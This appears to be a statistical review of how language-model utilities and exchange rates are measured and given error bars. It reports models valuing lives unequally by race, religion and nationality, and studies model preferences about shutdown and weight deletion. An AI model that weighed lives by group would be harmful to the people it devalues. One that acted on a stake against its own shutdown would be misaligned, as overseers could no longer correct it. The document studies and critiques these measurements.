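Trhlik and colleagues (June 2026) used this ratio to test whether a model's tradeoffs stay the same when its task changes. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and with no task (the neutral context). The 50 outcomes include gains and debts from $1 to $100 million, a death averted in each of seven world regions, and events such as nuclear war. They fitted utilities separately in each context and set the utility of "no change" to zero.

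For each pair of outcomes, they calculated |μ_A/μ_B| in all five contexts and divided the largest value by the smallest. A result of 1 would mean the ratio was the same in every context.

| Model | Median pair | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.69 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.15 | 10 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 2.33 | 46 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 156 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 76 |
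| All five | 2.47 | 38 |

They conclude that a model's exchange rates depend on the context. The choice of zero matters much more than the noise scale. A change in the noise scale would cancel in every ratio, so it can't have produced these results by itself.

Trhlik and colleagues decided against standardizing the utilities in each context because zero would then be each context's own mean, and the baseline would move between contexts. For example, suppose no change, $1 million, a life saved and a war have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and −7. The mean is −1, so after centering, the life has a utility of 3 and the money 2, a ratio of 1.5. If another context lowers only the war's utility, to −11, the mean falls to −2 and the ratio becomes 4/3. With "no change" at zero, the ratio is 2 in both contexts, as it should be if the context only affected the war.

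This argument is correct, but the anchor's own utility can also change. Mistral's utility for the status quo was much lower in the Reddit context than elsewhere. Setting "no change" back to zero would then raise the utility of every other outcome. Suppose a life and $1 million have utilities of 3 and 1.5, a ratio of 2. If the utility of the status quo drops by 0.5 and nothing else changes, resetting it to zero raises them to 3.5 and 2, and the ratio falls to 1.75. This may be part of the reason Mistral has the longest tail in the table.

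Near-zero utilities could explain the whole tail. Leaving out "no change", there are 49 outcomes and 1,176 pairs. Each outcome appears in 48 pairs, so any two outcomes account for 95 pairs, or 8%. The list includes receiving $1 and owing $1, which should both be close to "no change". If the utility of receiving $1 were 0.01 in one context and 0.38 in another, and the other utilities stayed the same, every ratio involving it would change by a factor of 38. Two such outcomes would be enough to fill the top 5% of pairs, and three the top 10%.

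Outcomes with utilities close to zero can't so easily explain the median, because about 15 of the 49 outcomes would have to be close to zero before half the pairs included one. Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the calculation with $1 million or $100 million as the denominator, which should usually be well away from zero. The ratio of a life-saving outcome to one of these sums still changed by a median factor of 1.89.

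They take this to mean that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. That would follow if utility were proportional to money, but the curves in the original study were logarithmic. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1.5 and each tenfold increase in money adds 0.25. A life with a utility of 1.5 is then worth $1 million. If its utility rises by a factor of 1.89, to 2.84, matching it takes more than $200 billion. The study can't provide the other kind of rate between lives because its questions covered only one death or one year of life at a time, so it has no curve for how utility grows with the number of lives saved.

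Estimation error also raises the median somewhat, because the largest of five estimates divided by the smallest will exceed 1 even if the true ratio never changes. Random errors of about 20% in each ratio would typically produce a result of about 1.6, and errors of about 40% would produce 2.47. With 980 answers per outcome in each context, sampling error should be smaller than that for most pairs, though not for those near zero. Trhlik and colleagues ran their paraphrase and temperature checks on country rankings, so there is no direct estimate of how much these ratios vary when the context stays the same.

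Some of their evidence depends only on the order of outcomes, which stays the same if the zero moves or the noise scale changes. The overall order was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying and copying itself above averting one death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions when writing a vlog script, and in none in the other three contexts. These changes in rank are better evidence that context matters than any of the ratios are.

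They also repeated the experiment with Qwen3 without letting it reason first. The median shift in its ratios was 1.36. They compare this with 2.47, the figure for all five models, but Qwen3's own figure with reasoning was 2.33. The drop is still large, and they infer that reasoning amplifies the effect of context. A simple change in noise scale would cancel in these ratios too, but some of the drop could come from estimates being more precise without reasoning, because sampled reasoning adds noise.

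### Rerunning the exchange rates between lives

The exchange rates between human lives drew the most attention, and readers of the original paper tested them in 2025. One reader reran the released code on GPT-4o and argued that the prompt was ambiguous. The model has to say which of two states of the world it would prefer, such as 600 Christians or 500 Muslims being saved from terminal illness. A model might take these as two pieces of news, in which case choosing one doesn't mean the other group dies.

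The reader therefore added the consequences to each option, so that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, or the reverse. The reader intended the same choice as in the original, but the rates moved much closer to 1. Each rate in this table is the value of one life relative to one life in the reference group.

| Group and reference | Original wording | Reworded | Factor by which the log of the rate shrank |
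| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, relative to Japan | 0.16 | 0.60 | 3.6 |
| Nigeria, relative to Japan | 1.87 | 1.21 | 3.3 |
| Christian, relative to atheist | 0.17 | 0.73 | 5.6 |
| Muslim, relative to atheist | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

With the new wording, one Japanese life was worth about 1.7 American lives, compared with 6.2 with the original wording. Even the rerun with the original wording gave less extreme results than the paper, which reported about ten American lives per Japanese life and ten Christian lives per atheist life. The reader used the model's answer probabilities instead of sampled answers, which might explain some of the difference. The paper's first author said the team's own rates were nearly identical across runs.

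A lower noise scale can't explain the effect of rewording, because it would have left all four rates unchanged. A steeper response to numbers could explain it, since spelling out the deaths could make the model respond more strongly to how many people die without changing how it ranks the groups. If the slopes for all groups rose by the same factor, the logs of all the rates would shrink by that factor. The two country results are close to this pattern, with factors of 3.6 and 3.3. The religion results aren't, so the relative standing of the religious groups probably changed as well. Publishing the slopes along with the rates would show whether this explanation is correct.

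The first author replied that the team had designed the options as news about the world, relative to an assumed baseline. A prompt stating that only one group survives describes a different state of the world, so the utilities from the two wordings needn't match. This is a reasonable defense of the fitted utilities, but it weakens the paper's claim that GPT-4o "is willing to trade off" lives, because a trade means giving up one thing to get another, and the reworded prompt describes that more clearly.

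The distinction matters because news can carry other information. The reader's example was a person saved from malaria. In Nigeria this is good news, but in the United States it also suggests that malaria may be spreading, so a model could prefer the Nigerian news without valuing American lives less. The first author answered that the study specified terminal illness, which occurs everywhere. This reduces the problem, but a model may still expect healthcare to differ between countries.

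The reader also noticed some obvious errors in the fitted utilities, such as $600,000 ranking above $800,000, and suggested building the logarithmic curve into the first fit. Under the logistic formula, the model would then choose N units of X over M units of Y with probability

Λ((a_X ln N + b_X − a_Y ln M − b_Y)/s).

Estimating the exchange rate in a single step needs only two numbers per good instead of one or more for every quantity, so each estimate draws on more answers. The first author preferred to fit the outcomes separately because this lets researchers test whether the utilities follow a logarithmic curve. A researcher could do both by testing the curve first and then estimating the rate in a single step.

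In the same discussion, the first author said that letting models reason before they answered brought the rates "much closer to 1", but gave no figures. He compared the two sets of results to people's quick and considered judgments, and agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. As with rewording, a change in noise scale alone can't explain the shift. Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning made models respond more strongly to differences in utility, but a uniform increase cancels out of the rates. Either the preferences between groups became weaker or the response to numbers stronger. For example, if the utility gaps between groups stayed the same and every slope doubled, a rate of 10 would fall to √10, or 3.2.

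This is compatible with the finding that reasoning made Qwen3's tradeoffs depend more on context. Reasoning could bring an exchange rate closer to 1 when there is no surrounding task and still make it vary more between tasks.

Later in 2025, a blogger applied a similar method to newer models. GPT-5 valued most racial groups about equally but valued a white person's life at about one-twentieth of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white person's life at one-eighth of a Black person's and one-eighteenth of a South Asian person's. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to treating races and sexes equally.

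Because these rates are scale-free, differences in noise scale alone can't explain the contrast between GPT-5 and Grok. But a model with a higher rate doesn't necessarily have a stronger preference between groups. With a slope of 0.2, a rate of 20 corresponds to a utility gap of 0.6 between one life and another, so the model would save the favored person 65% of the time. With a slope of 1, the same rate corresponds to a gap of 3, and the model would save that person 95% of the time.

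Some of the blogger's results also depend heavily on the label for a group. In the immigration test, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other category and "illegal aliens" less than every category except immigration officers, although the two terms refer to largely the same people. Both utilities come from the same model, so its noise scale can't explain the difference. The model seems to respond to the words' connotations, which makes it hard to treat the exchange rate as the value the model places on a person's life.

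A rate near 1 also needs checking, because a model that answers at random could have such a rate. Its slope is near zero and it shows almost no gap between groups, so its rate is one tiny number divided by another and could take any value. A model that ignores group identity and always saves more people has a rate of 1 and a steep slope. To show that Grok 4 Fast treats groups equally, a researcher would also need to show that it reliably prefers saving more people to saving fewer.

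## Confidence intervals and what resampling leaves out

Every utility gap and exchange rate is an estimate from a limited number of answers, so it needs an error bar. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of a study. The analyst decides what counts as a repetition, which could mean asking the same questions again or asking new ones in new words.

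### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap imitates these repetitions by drawing new data sets from the original one. An analyst can use it to compare two language models as follows.

1. Draw a data set of the original size from the observed answers, with replacement, so that some answers appear several times and others not at all.
2. Refit the random-utility model to each language model's resampled answers.
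3. Normalize the new utilities with the usual rule, using the *new* values of the anchors, or of the mean and standard deviation.
4. Compute the quantity of interest, such as the difference between the two models' normalized gaps.
5. Repeat these steps a few thousand times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) uses a similar procedure to rank language models on creative tasks. It resamples the tasks, refits a Bradley–Terry model whose utilities sum to zero, and reports a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The fit also penalizes large utilities. The penalty is the same in every replicate, so the interval doesn't reflect how a different penalty would change the result.

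The third step is easy to get wrong. In the four-outcome example, the two-anchor rule gave the park a value of 4 for Model 1, a gap of 2 divided by an anchor gap of 0.5. Suppose each gap comes from 400 direct choices. An analyst who divides every replicate by the original 0.5 gets an interval of about 3.4 to 4.6. Recomputing the anchor gap in each replicate gives about 2.7 to 6.8, because the anchor gap is uncertain too.

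The same problem arises whenever one fit uses the results of another. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how winning or losing small sums would feel, then tested whether these ratings explained the models' choices between gambles. For that test they kept the fitted rating curves fixed in every replicate, and they warn that the intervals leave out the uncertainty in the curves.

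Even when the analyst normalizes correctly, the intervals leave out some uncertainty. If a study has only two outcomes, standardizing always gives them values of −1 and 1. A bootstrap of 100 answers would then produce an interval of zero width whether the model picked its favorite 75% or 95% of the time. With more outcomes the intervals have some width, but they reflect only uncertainty about the outcomes' relative spacing, not about their overall spread in noise units.

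### What each unit of resampling represents

In the first step, the analyst can draw individual answers or larger units.

| Unit drawn | Variation it allows for | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to each pair | random sampling of tokens | the model would give similar utilities if asked the same questions again |
| Pairs | which pairs the researcher asked about, including any odd ones | other pairs of the same outcomes would give similar utilities |
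| Outcomes | which outcomes are on the list | a summary, such as a correlation between two models, would be similar for other outcomes of the same kinds |
| Prompt wordings | how the researcher phrased the questions | other wordings like these would give similar results |

Resampling outcomes makes sense only for summaries. A claim about the value of one Japanese life concerns that outcome in particular.

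The choice of what to resample can matter more than the amount of data. Suppose a researcher measures one utility gap with five wordings, using 200 answers for each, and gets 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 noise units, an average of 1.5. Resampling answers within each wording gives an interval of about 1.3 to 1.7, while resampling the wordings gives 0.9 to 2.1. With 20,000 answers per wording, the interval from resampling answers would shrink to 1.48 to 1.52, but the interval from resampling wordings would stay about the same. Even that wider interval is too narrow, because five wordings are a very small sample. A t interval, which corrects for small samples, runs from 0.5 to 2.5.

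Resampling should keep together observations that share a source of variation. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), four language models wrote research proposals based on 200 sets of papers, and an AI judge compared every pair of proposals within each set, for a total of 1,200 comparisons. The six comparisons from each set involve the same papers and the same four proposals. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons widened the intervals for the models' Bradley–Terry scores by 11% to 27%, but the ranking was the same in all 10,000 replicates.

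Marks and Vollberg resample whole "LLM-participants". Each is a separate run of the same model, with its own random seed determining which questions it gets and in what order. They state that their intervals reflect variation in the questions, their order and the sampling of tokens for one model under one set of prompts, and don't extend to other models or other versions of the same model. Because the participants are all runs of one model, thirty of them are not comparable to thirty people.

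A bootstrap can't include conditions that the researcher never tried. Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates shift by a median factor of 2.47 between deployment contexts, which resampling answers to a neutral prompt could not have revealed. Resampling a set of tasks also can't add tasks that are missing from it. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) averaged models' scores over a set of tasks and resampled the tasks. One model came first in 52% of replicates and another in 42%. Leaving out a single task lowered the first figure to 27% and raised the second to 67%.

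### Intervals for differences between models

Readers often judge whether two models differ by checking whether their intervals overlap, but this can miss a real difference. Suppose two models have normalized gaps of 1.0 and 1.5, each with a standard error of 0.15. Their 95% intervals are 0.71 to 1.29 and 1.21 to 1.79, which overlap. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.5 has a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21. Its 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.92, which excludes zero, so the data support a difference. The overlap check is too strict because it in effect adds the two standard errors, which gives 0.30 instead of 0.21.

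The interval is often narrower still when both models answer the same questions. If a wording makes every model's gaps larger, subtraction removes much of that effect. This requires drawing the same questions for both models in each replicate, as *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* does. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the interval in the example narrows to 0.31 to 0.69. No rule about whether two separate intervals overlap can account for this correlation, because the intervals contain no information about it.

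A related mistake is to conclude that two models differ because an effect is statistically significant in one and not in the other. Readers could make this mistake with Helzner's temperature results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Testing many pairs of models also produces false differences by chance. A survey of 23 models has 253 pairs, so if all the models were identical, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 13 false differences on average. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) handles this with simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that they should all contain their true values at once with the stated probability. It treats the order of two models as resolved only if the interval for their difference excludes zero.

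None of these intervals accounts for the choice of unit, because every replicate uses the same normalization. With enough answers, the two models in the four-outcome example would differ significantly both in noise units and under the two-anchor rule, but in opposite directions.

### Deterministic answers and the zero-width interval

The bootstrap fails when a model's answers never vary. If the model picked X ten times out of ten, every resample also contains ten X's, so the interval for the choice probability runs from 1 to 1. With the half-choice rule, every replicate gives a gap of 3.04. The gap therefore appears to have no uncertainty, even though its size depends mostly on the rule.

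The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), has the same flaw because it equals zero when p is 1. An exact binomial interval is better because it includes the probabilities that could plausibly have produced the data. A model that picks X with probability p does so ten times in a row with probability p¹⁰, which falls below 2.5% when p is less than 0.69. The exact 95% interval is therefore 0.69 to 1, and the log-odds gap lies between ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.8, and infinity.

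*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares such methods on simulated test scores, which pose the same problem as repeated choices. In small samples, intervals from the standard formula and the bootstrap contained the true value too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Exact intervals were somewhat too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well for small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely.

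| Method, for 10 choices out of 10 | Choice probability | Gap in noise units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap with the half-choice rule | 1 to 1 before adding half-choices | 3.04 to 3.04 |
| Exact binomial | 0.69 to 1 | 0.81 to infinity |
| Wilson | 0.72 to 1 | 0.96 to infinity |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.72 to 0.998 | 0.92 to 6.1 |

The three better methods roughly agree on the lower limit. The Bayesian upper limit of 6.1 comes from the prior and would change with a different one. For a model like this, the data support only a lower bound, such as "at least 0.8 noise units".

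Bayesian intervals also allow comparison of a deterministic model with one whose choices vary. If one model picks X ten times out of ten and another seven times out of ten, uniform priors give a 95% probability that the first has the higher choice probability. If both pick X every time, the data don't show which has the larger utility gap.

Resampling also causes problems when the original fit is barely finite. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, a single choice of Z over X kept the fitted gaps finite. If the ten answers to that pair are resampled, 35% of the replicates omit this choice, and in those replicates separation makes the gaps infinite. The upper end of the percentile interval is then infinite, unless a penalty or an iteration limit replaces it with an arbitrary number.

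Researchers can prevent this problem by asking about intermediate outcomes. Suppose two outcomes are 6 noise units apart. If a researcher asks the model to compare them directly 300 times, the chance that all the answers agree is 48%. Suppose the researcher instead finds two outcomes in between, which divide the gap into three steps of 2 units, and asks about each step 100 times. The model should then pick the better outcome about 88% of the time at each step. The sum of the three steps estimates the full gap with a standard error of about 0.53 units. Adding the steps assumes that all three comparisons have the same noise scale.

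Marks and Vollberg designed their gambling questions with this in mind. When a gamble involved only gains or only losses, half of the trials offered a sure amount within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. In their second study, about stock trading, the language models still chose almost deterministically in most conditions. Marks and Vollberg therefore do not interpret a language model's loss aversion, the extra weight it gives to losses, when the fitted model predicts at least 98% of its choices. Only one of the six combinations of model and condition in the second study fell below that threshold. Studies of utility gaps could sensibly adopt a similar rule.

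When researchers can read the logits, token sampling adds no uncertainty. The logits still vary between pairs and wordings, so researchers can resample the pairs and wordings instead.

### Ratios with a small denominator

Calculating exchange rates or Buchanan and Foster's risk aversion β involves dividing one estimate by another. If the denominator could plausibly be zero, the ratio could be enormous, and the common methods for computing intervals handle this case differently.

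If two goods, X and Y, have utility curves with the same slope a, the log of their exchange rate is R = D/a, where D is the utility of one Y minus the utility of one X. D and a have standard errors s_D and s_a, and we assume their errors are independent.

The delta method approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimate. It gives R a standard error of |R|√((s_D/D)² + (s_a/a)²) and an interval symmetric around R.

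Fieller's method avoids dividing. If r is the true ratio, then D − ra should be zero apart from estimation error. The method keeps every r for which

(D − ra)² ≤ 1.96²(s_D² + r²s_a²).

The percentile bootstrap recomputes D/a in each replicate and takes percentiles of the results.

The table shows 95% intervals for the log of the rate when D is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 and the slope has a standard error of 0.08. For the bootstrap, D and a follow normal distributions.

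| Slope | D/a | Delta method | Fieller | Percentile bootstrap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.30 to 0.73 | 0.30 to 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 to 4.7 | 1.2 to 11.8 | 1.1 to 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −3.1 to 13.1 | above 1.7 or below −8.6 | −41 to 50 |

With a slope of 1, all three methods put the exchange rate between about 1.3 and 2.1. With a slope of 0.2, the estimated rate is 12, and the interval is 1.4 to 109 by the delta method and 3.2 to about 135,000 by Fieller's. The data are good evidence that the model favors Y, but they barely constrain how many X it would give up.

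A slope of 0.1 is only 1.25 standard errors from zero, so Fieller's method excludes only a middle range of values and sets no upper limit on the rate. The values it keeps below −8.6 correspond to a negative slope, which would mean that the model prefers less of a good to more. The bootstrap interval is finite but useless, because about 11% of the replicates have a negative slope, and the ratio jumps from very large positive numbers to very large negative ones as the slope crosses zero.

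An infinite interval is the correct result, though it may look like a defect. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains a theorem by Gleser and Hwang: any method that can't produce unbounded intervals for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. This applies to the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap. Franz also warns against reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite, because the remaining intervals can have a much lower confidence level than stated. A study that published exchange rates only for goods with finite intervals would have this problem.

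The choice of method matters less in less extreme cases. Hole (2007), in *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay*, simulated data on how much people would pay for a good, which is also a ratio of coefficients. The delta method, Fieller's method and two simulation methods, including the bootstrap, usually gave similar and reasonably accurate results. The delta method was the most accurate with well-behaved data, and the bootstrap performed better with noisy data and a misspecified model. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) found that the percentile bootstrap reached its stated confidence level with smaller samples than the delta method. When the denominator was near zero, the delta method could fall short of that level even in fairly large samples, with no sign of the problem in its output.

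Analysts should therefore first check how many standard errors the denominator is from zero. Buchanan and Foster use the delta method for β, which is justified by this test because the return coefficient is at least five standard errors from zero in all twelve models. Even the smallest coefficient, for Llama 3.1 (8B), is nearly twenty standard errors from zero. But neither the delta method nor Fieller's could have predicted how far that model's β moved when the wording changed, because the standard errors came from a single wording.

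### More repeats or more prompt formats

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured how much depends on the form of the question. It is a small study from a research sprint, and it put 15 outcomes relevant to AI welfare, such as shutdown and losing memory between conversations, to eight models. Each model faced every outcome in five prompt formats, five times per format:

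- a choice between two described states of the world
- a task in which the model collects points until an attached cost, graded in numbers, becomes too high
- the same task with the cost graded in words
- a direct question about the exchange rate between two outcomes
- a prediction of which of two outcomes the model would choose

The balanced analysis requires a score in every cell, so it excludes Hermes 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.1 (70B), which had too many gaps, and covers the other five models. Hermes 3 often ran into the limit on answer length. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18% of the scored questions and answered exactly zero to every usable exchange-rate question. Resampling the remaining models' answers cannot show what the excluded models prefer.

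Hung then divided the variance of the scores into components, three of which matter for comparing models. The part of a model's profile that is specific to that model and stays the same across formats has a variance of 0.028. The part that is specific to the model but changes with the format has a variance of 0.196, seven times as large. The variance between repeats of the same question is 0.328.

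The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in a model's measured profile that comes from the stable part. With F formats and K repeats of each, it is

0.028/(0.028 + 0.196/F + 0.328/(FK)).

This gives 0.35 for the full design of five formats and five repeats, and 0.05 for one format asked once. The number of repeats K appears only in the last term, so repeating a question doesn't change the middle one. Doubling the repeats from five to ten raises the coefficient from 0.35 to 0.38, but doubling the formats raises it to 0.52. Even with infinitely many repeats, the coefficient can't exceed 0.42 with five formats or 0.12 with one. A researcher who asked one format thousands of times and bootstrapped the answers would get very narrow intervals around a profile that another format might not reproduce.

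The formats may still measure something despite the low coefficient, because the five models agree with one another fairly well, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, which leaves little model-specific variance to find. The coefficient also varies widely between outcomes. It is 0.89 for human oversight and zero for four others, including the deletion of a model's weights.

Hung calculates that a coefficient of 0.80 would require about 38 formats, but this figure is uncertain because it assumes that new formats would resemble the five tested, which are not five independent methods. Averaged over the models, the choice format had a correlation of 0.99 with the prediction format, about zero with one points task, and −0.29 with the other. Hung had to write some of the wording for the second points task, and acknowledges that a reversed scale could have produced the negative correlation. The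 formats may also measure different things, since preferring one state of the world to another is not the same as giving up points to avoid it.

The analysis can't show whether one model has stronger preferences than another, because Hung put the formats on a common scale by standardizing the scores within each combination of model and format. Suppose one model gives three outcomes scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 10, 20 and 30. Both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Every combination now has the same spread, which removes any difference in the strength of the models' preferences before the analysis begins. Every combination also has an average of zero, so the overall differences between models, between formats, and between their combinations are zero by construction. As Hung points out, these zeros are not evidence that the models are alike.
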